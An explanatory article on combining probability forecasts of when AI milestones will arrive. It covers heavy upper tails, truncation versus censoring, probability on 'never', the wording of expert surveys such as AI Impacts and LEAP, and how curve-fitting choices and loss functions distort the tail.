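# Combining probability forecasts of AI capabilities that have long upper tails

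## What is being combined, and why the upper tail matters

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often come as probabilities spread over many years. A researcher might put a 10% chance on machines doing most human jobs by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Many people and organisations publish such forecasts, which differ by decades, and anyone who has to act on them needs a single set of probabilities. Statisticians use the term "pooling" for combining several probability distributions into one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) raises the same problem in weather forecasting, where atmospheric simulations and machine-learning models give different forecasts that somebody has to combine.

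AI forecasts are also hard to combine because they have long upper tails. The upper tail is the part of a distribution with the highest values, which are the latest dates in a forecast of when something will happen. Some forecasters leave a sizeable chance that a milestone will take a century or never happen. How an analyst treats that chance can move a forecast by decades.

Some of these forecasts come from surveys of researchers, which go back at least to a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers from 170 experts polled in 2012 and 2013, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) draws on 1,714 answers to a similar question. Standing panels put new questions to the same people repeatedly. One of them, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is the source of the figures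 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, large numbers of volunteers enter probabilities and revise them as news arrives. Other forecasts come from models, which extrapolate computing power or past results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

Each kind of source has known weaknesses. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that surveyed experts know the field but have no track record on this particular question. Platforms do well on short-term questions, but they need a checkable outcome, and that narrower target probably makes their dates earlier. Pooling also makes sense only if the sources are about the same event. In the 2023 researcher survey, the year with a 50% chance was 2047 for the question about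 every task and 2116 for the question about every occupation.

### Three forecasts and one decision

Suppose this problem is solved, and three credible sources, A, B and C, forecast the number of years until the same milestone. A ministry plans to run a monitoring office until the milestone is reached, at a cost of one million a year. It needs a single distribution to decide whether to take a ten-year lease or buy a building.

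All three forecasts are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. Two numbers then settle everything: the median $m$ and the standard deviation of the logarithm, $\sigma$. The probability that the wait is at most $x$ years is

$$F(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(x/m)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the same probability for a standard bell curve.

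| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median $m$ (years) | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Log standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Peak of the density (years) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 10% quantile (years) | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 90% quantile (years) | 10.8 | 54 | 273 |
| Mean (years) | 6.0 | 24.7 | 123 |
| Probability within 10 years | 88% | 34% | 18% |

The function $F$ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF). It gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value, and it rises from zero towards one. Quantiles are the inverse of the CDF. The 90% quantile is the value below which 90% of the probability lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. The density is the slope of the CDF. It is higher where the probability is more concentrated, and the area under it between two dates is the probability that the milestone falls between them. The peak of the density is a poor summary of these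 forecasts. C is by far the most sceptical of the three, yet its density peaks earlier than B's, because C spreads most of its probability thinly over a very long range of later dates.

The mean is the average of all possible waiting times, each weighted by its probability. For the lognormal it is $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so it grows very fast with $\sigma$. The choice between leasing and buying depends mostly on the probability of arrival within ten years, which ranges from 18% to 88% across the ministry's three sources. The ministry's expected total bill depends on the mean, and ranges from 6 million to 123 million across the same sources.

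### Heavy tails and infinite means

C's mean is three times its median because of its tail. The 10% of C's probability that lies beyond 273 years supplies 59% of the mean. A tail is heavy if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so that rare extreme values can dominate the mean. Every lognormal has a heavy tail, though its effect is slight when $\sigma$ is as small as A's.

A lognormal mean is at least always finite. For some distributions it is not. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, a power law, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write as

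$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge \theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the smallest possible value and $\alpha$, the tail exponent, sets how fast the tail thins out. The median is $\theta\,2^{1/\alpha}$, which is finite for every $\alpha$. The mean is $\theta\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha$ is above 1, and infinite when $\alpha$ is 1 or less. (Some authors quote the exponent of the density, which is larger by one, so their threshold is 2.) Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that when the mean is infinite, any actual sample still has a finite average, but that average varies widely between samples and is occasionally enormous, so it is no guide to the next sample.

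Chen and Wang point out that infinite means arise easily. For example, if $U$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then $1/U$ has an infinite mean. Waiting times can easily take that form. Suppose a milestone needs 10 units of progress, and the yearly speed of progress is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 unit. The wait is 10 divided by the speed, and the chance that it exceeds $t$ years is $10/t$, which is a Pareto distribution with $\theta = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$. The median wait is 20 years, but the mean is infinite because speeds close to zero are possible and produce waits without limit.

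An analyst can make the mean finite by imposing a maximum, but the mean then depends on the maximum chosen. In this example, counting every wait longer than 100 years as 100 gives a mean of 33 years. A maximum of 1,000 years gives 56, and 10,000 gives 79. Chen and Wang warn that imposing bounds on an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results.

A few very late answers can distort the mean of a survey on AI timelines, although a handful of answers can't show whether the underlying forecasts have infinite means. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so outliers were possible only on the late side. For the 50% point, their median was 2040 and their mean was 2081. The gap is far larger in later surveys. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates the number of years until researchers expected a 50%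 chance of full automation of labour. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Medians and other quantiles are therefore usually safer summaries of date forecasts, and a mean is unreliable unless one knows how much the tail contributed to it.

### Four ways to handle a limit

Forecasts often have an upper limit, for example because a form offers no year after 2100 or a chart stops at 50 years. Analysts handle the probability beyond the limit in several ways, and "cutting off the tail" can mean any of them. The choice matters a lot for Source C with a 50-year limit, because 44% of its probability lies beyond that point.

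Truncation removes all probability beyond the limit, which leaves C with a total of 56%. Renormalisation restores the total to 100% by dividing every remaining probability by 0.56. Textbooks usually combine the two steps and call the result a truncated distribution, but only the second step changes the near-term forecast. It raises C's chance of arrival within ten years from 18% to 32% without any new evidence about that period.

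Censoring a value means recording that it lies beyond the limit, but not where. C's forecast would give a 44% probability to "more than 50 years". The CDF stays correct up to 50 years and is unspecified after that. Capping replaces every value beyond the limit with the limit itself, so C's forecast would put 44% of the probability at exactly 50 years.

| Source C, limit at 50 years | Median (years) | Mean (years) | Within 10 years | Beyond 50 years |
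|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 40 | 123 | 18% | 44% |
| Truncated and renormalised | 16.7 | 19.5 | 32% | 0% |
| Censored | 40 | unknown, at least 32.9 | 18% | 44%, dates unknown |
| Capped | 40 | 32.9 | 18% | 0%, with 44% at exactly 50 |

Renormalising causes most of the distortion. It gives C, the most sceptical of the three sources, a median close to B's, and including this version of C in a pool shifts the combined forecast earlier. The renormalised figures are valid as C's forecast on the condition that the milestone comes within 50 years, but they are misleading when reported without that condition.

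Capping and censoring preserve a forecast's median as long as the limit lies above it. With a limit of 30 years, more than half of C's probability would lie beyond the limit, so the capped median would be 30 and the censored one "more than 30".

### Probability on "never"

Some forecasters think a milestone may never come. The probability they put on "never" belongs to no date, so their CDFs level off below one. Suppose we add a 20% chance of "never" to C and keep the old shape for the remaining 80%. The CDF becomes $0.8\,F(x)$. The median moves from 40 years to about 65, the 90% quantile no longer exists, and the mean is infinite, as it is with any nonzero chance of "never". If that chance were above 50%, there would be no median either.

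Müller and Bostrom gave their respondents a box marked "never" beside the year for each probability. Of the respondents, 1.2% ticked it at the 10% point, 4.1% at the 50% point, and 16.5% at the 90% point. A tick at the 90% point means that the respondent's probability never reaches 90%, not that they thought the milestone impossible, and many of the same people gave a year for the 50% point. A flat "never" is a stronger answer. In a poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which Müller and Bostrom also report, 50 of 123 participants (41%) said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

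Müller and Bostrom left the ticks out of their averages, which has the same effect as renormalising. If they did the same for their medians, the published median of 2075 for the 90% point is the middle of 142 answers. Counting the 28 ticks at the late end, where they belong, would move the median to roughly the 60th percentile of those 142 answers, which is 2075 or later. The 50% point has only seven ticks, so its median would hardly move.

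The LEAP panel handled this better by splitting the question in two. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The panel's demanding definition of AGI is roughly a system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a competitive cost. Assuming this agreement happens before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is only illustrative, because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers and may not describe any one expert. On these numbers, the unconditional 50% point is somewhere in the late 2050s, so "experts say 2050" would be a misreading. The remaining 20% covers both "after 2100" and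 "never", which the published figures do not separate.

### Dates and levels

A date forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a given milestone, while a level forecast estimates how capable they will be by a given date. LEAP asked experts for both kinds of forecast about the time horizon tracked by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, in this case 80%. The median date forecast gave a 50% chance that the horizon will reach eight hours by 2030, and the median level forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

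One identity connects the two kinds. Let $T$ be the date when systems first reach level $\ell$, and let $L_t$ be the best level that any system has reached by date $t$. Then

$$P(T \le t) = P(L_t \ge \ell),$$

because both sides describe the same event. A 50% chance of eight hours by the end of 2030 is therefore also a level forecast for the end of 2030, with a median of eight hours.

People do not necessarily answer the two kinds of question consistently. The horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened in April 2026. The forecast of 3.4 hours by December implies growth by a factor of 2.3 in about eight months. Growth from 3.4 to eight hours is a similar factor, 2.4, but the date forecast implies that it will take three to four years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but it seems at least as likely that the two wordings led them to think about progress differently. These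 are again medians of separate answers, so the gap may overstate any one person's inconsistency.

The identity also explains why a missing upper tail biases a date forecast towards faster progress and a level forecast towards slower progress. The upper tail contains the futures with slow progress in a date forecast, but those with fast progress in a level forecast. Cutting C at 50 years and renormalising brought its median forward from 40 years to 16.7, so the milestone looks nearer than C's author believes. Suppose a level forecast has the same shape as B, but is in hours of task length at some future date, with a median of 15 hours and a mean of 24.7. Cutting it at 40 hours and renormalising lowers the median to 12.2 hours and the mean to 14.6, so progress looks slower. The chance of a 40-hour horizon by that date also falls from 16% to zero.

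Pooling can make the two errors harder to notice. If an analyst converts a level forecast with its upper tail cut off into dates, the result lacks early arrivals. A date forecast with its upper tail cut off lacks late ones. When the analyst pools the two, the combined forecast is too thin at both ends, though its middle may look reasonable.

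## Asking forecasters for the upper tail

An analyst can treat the upper tail of a forecast properly only if the forecaster had a way to report it, and many questionnaires don't provide one. Some stop at a year that the forecaster considers too early, and others have no place for "never". Small changes in wording can also move the answers by decades.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

A survey designer who wants to know when a milestone will arrive can fix a few years and ask for the probability of arrival by each, or fix a few probabilities and ask for the year that goes with each. Someone whose beliefs match Source C would answer the first kind of question with 18%, 32% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years, and the second kind with 5.9, 40 and 273 years for 10%, 50% and 90%.

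Both sets of answers come from the same curve, but the second gives more information about the tail. From the first set, an analyst learns that half of C's probability lies after 40 years but not where, so the forecast is censored. The second set also gives the 90% quantile, so only the last 10% of the probability has no date.

The best evidence on how people respond to the two formats comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading AI venues. As Adamczewski describes, half of the respondents get fixed years and the other half fixed probabilities. The split is random, and each person sees one format throughout, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The fixed years are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for the automation of all tasks, and 10, 20 and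 50 for all occupations. The fixed probabilities are 10%, 50% and 90% in both cases. These were the median answers in 2023:

| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed years** | | |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Probability within 50 years | not asked | 10% |
| **Fixed probabilities** | | |
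| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Respondents got one of the two formats at random, so the two halves should roughly agree. For tasks, however, the half given fixed years put a 10% chance at 10 years and a 50% chance at 40, while the other half put them at 5 and 20 years. For occupations, the only direct comparison is at 10%, where the answers were 50 and 40 years.

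The gap also appears in questions about single jobs. For retail salespeople, the median respondent given fixed years gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the other half, about 85% named 2043 or earlier as the year by which automation had a 50% chance.

Respondents who give probabilities for fixed years report a larger upper tail, but they can't say where it lies. Respondents who give years for fixed probabilities can date most of the tail, but they report a smaller one. Their median answer left only 10% for the time after 50 years, while the median in the other half left 50% for the time after 40. The answers don't show which format is more accurate. The tail may be smaller with fixed probabilities because asking for the year of a 90% chance assumes that such a year exists, which may lead people to expect the milestone to happen.

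AI Impacts merged the two formats in its headline results. Adamczewski accepts this but notes that some readers would rather call expert opinion on this question unstable than say that experts disagree.

### Every task or every occupation

The two columns of the table differ even more than the formats do, and that difference is harder to justify. AI Impacts defines the task milestone as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupation milestone is the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents were asked to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. In the 2023 results, however, the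 50% point for occupations came 69 years after the 50% point for tasks.

The survey team wrote that they did not know the reason for the gap. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggested that respondents might expect people to keep AI out of at least one job, or expect someone to go on working. This would explain the gap only if many respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility.

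The two questions also differed in other ways. The occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people of obstacles. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption excludes some of the slowest futures and so removes part of the upper tail, but the missing part is probably too small to explain the 69-year gap.

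The question's wording matters most in the upper tail. In the gamma curves that AI Impacts fitted to the answers, the probability reaches 80% in 2110 for questions about tasks and in 2843 for questions about occupations.

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, shows the same pattern. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% point was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years, down from 69 years in 2023 and about a century in 2022. AI Impacts again could not fully explain the gap. It also thinks that researchers at frontier AI companies, which publish less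 than they used to, are probably under-represented.

The upper tail has also moved between editions of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers for all occupations were 50, 100 and 200 years at 10%, 50% and 90% probability. By 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100 years. The 90% point halved while the 10% point fell by only a fifth, so a reader who followed only the 50% point would have missed most of the change.

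Later papers mostly report only the earlier of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave tasks only, one gave both, and none gave occupations only. That is a large imbalance, though in a small sample. Later papers can also misstate the definitions. Sarma and colleagues report the gap, but they describe the earlier milestone as machines that carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier to achieve than every task.

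Some questions are far less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked about human extinction and similar outcomes in four ways, and its *FAQ* reports that the median answers in 2023 were all 5% except one, which was 10%.

### Upper limits on forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a date question has a range with an open or closed limit at each end. Forecasters can't put any probability beyond a closed limit. Metaculus' *FAQ* recommends closed limits only where the answer cannot fall outside them, as with a vote share between 0 and 100%. The date of an AI milestone has no such maximum, so a closed upper limit forces forecasters to truncate and renormalise their beliefs. If the range stopped at 50 years, a forecaster who agreed with C would have to enter something like the version with a median of 16.7 years.

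With an open limit, forecasters can place probability outside the range. They build a forecast from up to five weighted logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped curves. Moving a curve to the edge of the range puts some of its probability beyond the limit. The screen shows the total probability above the limit as a single percentage, next to the median and quartiles.

For C and a 50-year range, that percentage would be 44%. The forecaster would have no way to indicate whether it meant 60 years, 600 years or never. C's upper quartile, 110 years, would also fall outside the range. The result is again a censored forecast, which is much better than a truncated one, but anyone who later wants C's full distribution has to guess the shape of almost half of it.

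Open limits let a platform settle its questions on time. Metaculus asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with a range that ended on 29 March 2022. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as "later than 29 March 2022". Under that resolution, forecasters who expected a launch in April were as correct as those who expected none at all.

A multiple-choice question could separate "after 2100" from "never", since its options only have to be mutually exclusive and cover every outcome. But no platform could score "never", because there is no date on which it would be proved correct.

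For outcomes that are hard to verify, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its LEAP panel to predict what the panellists themselves will say in the future. In one such question, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first published this as a plain probability and restored the original wording after criticism. The two readings can differ widely, because an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will say "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will.

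### Asking about "never"

Respondents may believe an event will never happen even if the form has no "never" option. AI Impacts let respondents type any number of years, and the huge mean answers for full automation of labour show that a few people entered enormous numbers. Some of them quite possibly meant "never", but an analyst can't tell them apart from people who made a mistake or were joking.

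The "never" box that Müller and Bostrom put beside each probability solves this, but it only roughly measures the probability of "never". Someone who ticks it at the 90% point could think the chance of "never" is 11% or 49%. If everyone ticked consistently, the published shares imply that 83.5% of respondents put at most 10% on "never", 12.4% put between 10% and 50%, 2.9% put between 50% and 90%, and 1.2% put more than 90%. The average probability of "never" could then be anywhere from 4% to 18%.

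Some polls offer "never" as one of several time brackets. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026, in which 3.9% chose the answer that AGI cannot be achieved. Each person could pick only one bracket. Someone who put 30% on "never" and 70% on the next ten years would have chosen a near bracket, and the poll would not have recorded the 30%. So 3.9% is the share of people for whom "never" was the best single answer, which could be far below the average probability of "never".

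The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters for the probability that the milestone will ever happen, and then for dates assuming it does. LEAP's AGI question has a similar structure, with 2100 as the cut-off.

### The highest quantile

The surveys by AI Impacts and by Müller and Bostrom asked for no quantile above 90%. Whether that is high enough depends on how heavy the tail is and what the forecast is for. The next table gives three high quantiles for each of the ministry's sources, with the share of the source's mean that comes from values beyond each quantile.

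| | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 years (25% of the mean lies beyond) | 13.4 years (15%) | 20 years (4%) |
| B | 54 years (39%) | 78 years (26%) | 154 years (9%) |
| C | 273 years (59%) | 472 years (44%) | 1,311 years (20%) |

For A, a 95% quantile would be enough. For C, even the 99% quantile leaves a fifth of the mean undetermined, and few people have a considered opinion about dates as distant as 3337. There is some evidence that respondents don't think carefully about the last few percent. When AI Impacts asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073, more than a quarter of respondents answered 100%. People who give that answer about a date five decades away are unlikely to give a meaningful 99% quantile.

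Surveys make better use of respondents' time by asking for the 90% quantile and then for the probability that the milestone comes after a given distant year. The two answers can be checked against each other, and the second question doesn't require respondents to name a distant year themselves.

Asking only for the median is much worse, because groups with similar near-term medians can disagree widely about later progress. In Forecasting Research Institute figures for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) gave a median of 3.5 hours and the public gave 3 hours, both close to the experts' 3.4. But the superforecasters' median date for reaching an eight-hour horizon was 2028, nine years earlier than the public's 2037.

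### Estimate, discuss, revise

Structured methods give respondents a second attempt. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research the question, then anonymously give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with their reasons. Each expert then sees a plot of everyone's answers, along with the reasons. The group discusses the differences and looks for counterarguments. Finally, everyone gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates with a formula.

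This procedure would catch many of the problems described above. A respondent who had overlooked the instruction about feasibility, or who had typed a million years to mean "never", would probably discover the mistake during the discussion. But Hanea and colleagues studied probabilities of events, such as whether a scientific result would replicate, rather than dates with long tails. They also report that critics question what upper and lower bounds mean when the forecast is the probability of a single event. Many researchers defend the bounds mainly as an aid to thinking, and Hanea and colleagues want more evidence that they help even in that way. The meaning of the bounds is not a problem for dates, because an organiser can define the upper bound as the 90% quantile.

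A more serious worry is that discussion could thin the tail. The only forecaster to put 30% on "never" may move towards the group without having heard a good argument. Anonymity reduces this pressure but may not remove it. Organisers should therefore keep the forecasts from both rounds and compare the upper tails before and after discussion. If the tail shrinks, the forecasters' written reasons should show whether an argument caused the change.

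### Questions for one milestone

The following set of questions would record the upper tail for the task milestone, "unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The respondent first reads the full definition, including the instruction about feasibility, but is not told to assume that science continues undisturbed.

1. What is the probability that this will ever be possible?
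2. What is the probability that it will be possible within 10 years? Within 50 years? Within 200 years?
3. Assume that it will be possible one day. After how many years would you put the chance at 50%? At 90%?
4. (With a chart of the respondent's answers.) You have put this much probability on "after 200 years" and this much on "never". Your answers to questions 2 and 3 differ here. What would you like to change?

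A random half of the respondents should get question 3 before question 2, so that the effect of the format can still be measured. The 200-year limit is based on the 2023 survey, in which about 85% of respondents given fixed probabilities put their 50% point for all occupations within 200 years. Most people would therefore have at least half of their probability inside the range, even for the later of the two milestones.

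We can use four invented forecasters to test whether the set picks up differences that the older formats miss. The first is C. The second's distribution has the same shape as C's but puts 20% on "never". The last two match C exactly for the first 40 years. After that, one puts all the remaining probability on "never", and the other spreads it evenly over the next 20 years.

| Forecaster | Within 10, 20, 40 years | Years at 10%, 50%, 90% | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
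|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18%, 32%, 50% | 5.9, 40, 273 | 100% | 18%, 56%, 86% | 40, 273 |
| C with 20% on "never" | 14%, 26%, 40% | 7.1, 65, never | 80% | 14%, 45%, 69% | 40, 273 |
| Within 40 years or never | 18%, 32%, 50% | 5.9, 40, never | 50% | 18%, 50%, 50% | 14.5, 33 |
| Within 60 years | 18%, 32%, 50% | 5.9, 40, 56 | 100% | 18%, 75%, 100% | 40, 56 |

With fixed years up to 40, three of the four forecasters give identical answers, although one of them is certain of success within 60 years and another puts 50% on "never". Fixed probabilities with a "never" box do better, but they don't distinguish a forecaster who puts 20% on "never" from one who puts 50% on it, since both tick the box only at 90%. The new questions distinguish all four forecasters and give the probability of "never" directly.

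Question 4 deals with differences between a respondent's answers in the two formats. A respondent who is certain the milestone will be reached might answer question 3 like the median respondent given fixed probabilities in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which puts 90% on reaching it within 50 years. The same person might answer question 2 roughly like the half given fixed years, which puts only a little over 50% on the same period. In the survey, different people gave these answers, so nobody had to reconcile them. Here, one person sees both on a chart and can decide which they meant. If they stand by both, the analyst should keep both curves and treat the difference as uncertainty about what that person believes.

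The table checks only the arithmetic. A pilot with real respondents would be needed to test whether they can answer question 1 consistently, for instance by asking them again a few weeks later.

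## Fitting a full distribution to a few answers

Even the question set above would record only six points of a forecaster's beliefs, and most surveys record three, but pooling usually requires more. For example, averaging two people's probabilities for 2050 requires a number from each, and someone who gave years for 10%, 50% and 90% may not have given a probability for 2050. Analysts therefore choose a family of distributions, adjust its parameters until the curve passes through or near the answers, and read the missing values off the curve.

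When everyone has answered the same question in the same format, an analyst can average the answers directly, and Adamczewski thinks this may then be preferable to fitting distributions. Analysts can rarely do this with the AI Impacts surveys, because they mix two answer formats and use different fixed years for tasks and occupations. "Within 10 years" also means a different calendar year in each edition.

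Fitting a curve also adds probabilities that the respondent never gave. People who took the AI Impacts survey typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to them. The LEAP panel asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so half of each forecaster's probability lies below the lowest answer or above the highest. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), warns that the fitted results may be less reliable there.

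### Two answers and three upper tails

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 20 years and a 90% quantile of 50 years. Three common families can match both answers exactly. One is the lognormal. The other two are the Weibull, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of components, and the log-logistic:

$$F_{\text{Weibull}}(x) = 1 - e^{-(x/\lambda)^k}, \qquad F_{\text{log-logistic}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + (x/m)^{-\beta}}.$$

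Each has two parameters, so two answers determine them.

- **Weibull.** The median requires $(20/\lambda)^k = \ln 2$ and the 90% quantile requires $(50/\lambda)^k = \ln 10$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $2.5^k = 3.32$, so $k = 1.31$ and $\lambda = 26.5$.
- **Lognormal.** The median is $m = 20$. The 90% quantile of the standard bell curve is 1.28, so $\sigma = \ln 2.5 / 1.28 = 0.715$.
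- **Log-logistic.** The median is again $m = 20$, and the odds of arrival within $x$ years, $F/(1-F)$, are $(x/m)^\beta$. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so $2.5^\beta = 9$ and $\beta = 2.40$.

| | Weibull | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within 5 years | 10.7% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 10% quantile (years) | 4.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Median (years) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% quantile (years) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
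| 99% quantile (years) | 85 | 106 | 136 |
| 99.9% quantile (years) | 116 | 182 | 356 |
| Chance of more than 200 years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 250 |
| Mean (years) | 24.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 |

With $k$ above 1, the Weibull's tail thins out faster than an exponential. The log-logistic's tail is heavier than the lognormal's, because far out it behaves like a Pareto distribution with tail exponent $\beta$. These differences come from the choice of distribution, since the forecaster said nothing about the last 10%. The Weibull also makes arrival within five years about four times as likely as the lognormal does.

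The means are close here because this forecaster is fairly confident, but they differ widely for Source C. Suppose the ministry knew only C's median of 40 years and 90% quantile of 273. A Weibull fit would give a mean of 103 years, a lognormal 123 and a log-logistic 287, so choosing the log-logistic over the Weibull would nearly triple the expected bill for the monitoring office. A log-logistic fit has an infinite mean whenever the 90% quantile is at least nine times the median.

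A third answer gives little information about the far tail. If the forecaster adds a 10% quantile of 8 years, that rules out the Weibull, but the other two families both fit perfectly. Their curves are never more than about one percentage point apart, yet their 99.9% quantiles differ by a factor of two. If the forecaster says 5 years instead, so that the three answers match the 2023 survey's median answers about tasks, the Weibull fits best. But an opinion about the next five years is hardly evidence about the next hundred, and it affects the far tail only because the choice of family links the two ends of the distribution.

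### Three answers and two parameters

AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, another two-parameter family, whose tail falls roughly exponentially. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports fitting a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves. Atkinson, citing AI Impacts as his inspiration, also fitted gamma distributions to a set of published AI timelines, but he combined the curves differently.

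Adamczewski objects that a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot generally satisfy three conditions. A lognormal can do so only if the median is the geometric mean of the 10% and 90% quantiles. It cannot match answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, for example, because the geometric mean of 5 and 50 is about 16. The gamma has a similar restriction, and AI Impacts gave no reason for imposing it on respondents' beliefs. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but a sizeable minority were very bad.

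The worst cases came from the way AI Impacts measured the misfit. A fitting program needs a loss function, a formula that scores each candidate curve, and it picks the curve with the lowest score. AI Impacts used the squared error in probabilities. If $p_i$ is the stated probability and $\hat p_i$ the curve's probability at the same date, the loss is

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2.$$

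In one of Adamczewski's examples, the respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution gave more than 99.98%. That turned odds of 9 to 1 into about 7,000 to 1, an error by a factor of 777. A less extreme fit, worse than about 84% of the others, missed a 10% answer by a factor of 13 in odds.

When a fit matches only two of the answers, the one it misses is always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the median. A curve that climbs too fast can overshoot a 90% answer by at most 10 percentage points, which adds at most 0.01 to the loss. Missing all three answers by 6 points each would add slightly more, so the program gets a lower loss by fitting two answers exactly and missing the third. A miss at the median, however, can reach 50 points and add 0.25.

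Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

$$L_{\text{log}} = -\sum_i \left[\,p_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\,\right].$$

As $\hat p_i$ approaches 1, $\ln(1-\hat p_i)$ falls without limit, so a curve that gives nearly 100% where the answer was 90% gets a very bad score. In Adamczewski's refits, the extreme errors in odds disappeared.

LEAP's analysts fit a gamma distribution, or a beta distribution for quantities with a fixed maximum. They measure the misfit in a third way, by least squares on the quantiles, which for a date would mean squared errors in years. A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can matter. A respondent gives 10 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 150 years for 90%, and the analyst fits a lognormal.

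| | Her answers | Squared error in probability | Log loss | Squared error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| Probability within 20 years | 50% | 50% | 38% | 47% |
| Probability within 150 years | 90% | 99.99% | 92% | 90% |
| Median (years) | 20 | 20 | 29 | 22 |
| 90% quantile (years) | 150 | 40 | 125 | 150 |
| 99% quantile (years) | not asked | 71 | 420 | 720 |

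Fitting a lognormal to the forecaster's answers by minimizing squared error in probability discards her upper tail and moves her 90% quantile from 150 years to 40. Minimizing squared error in years keeps her late answer, because misses there are largest in years, but it triples her chance of arrival within a decade. Log loss is the best of the three for someone who cares about the tail, but it still raises her median by nine years because no lognormal matches all her answers.

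### Curves that pass through every answer

The obvious remedy is a more flexible family of distributions. Adamczewski used his own interpolation-based distributions, which fit a smooth curve exactly through any number of answers. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves with his code. He also tried the three-parameter generalised gamma, but it could not match every set of three answers. He wrote that he knew of no three-parameter family that could.

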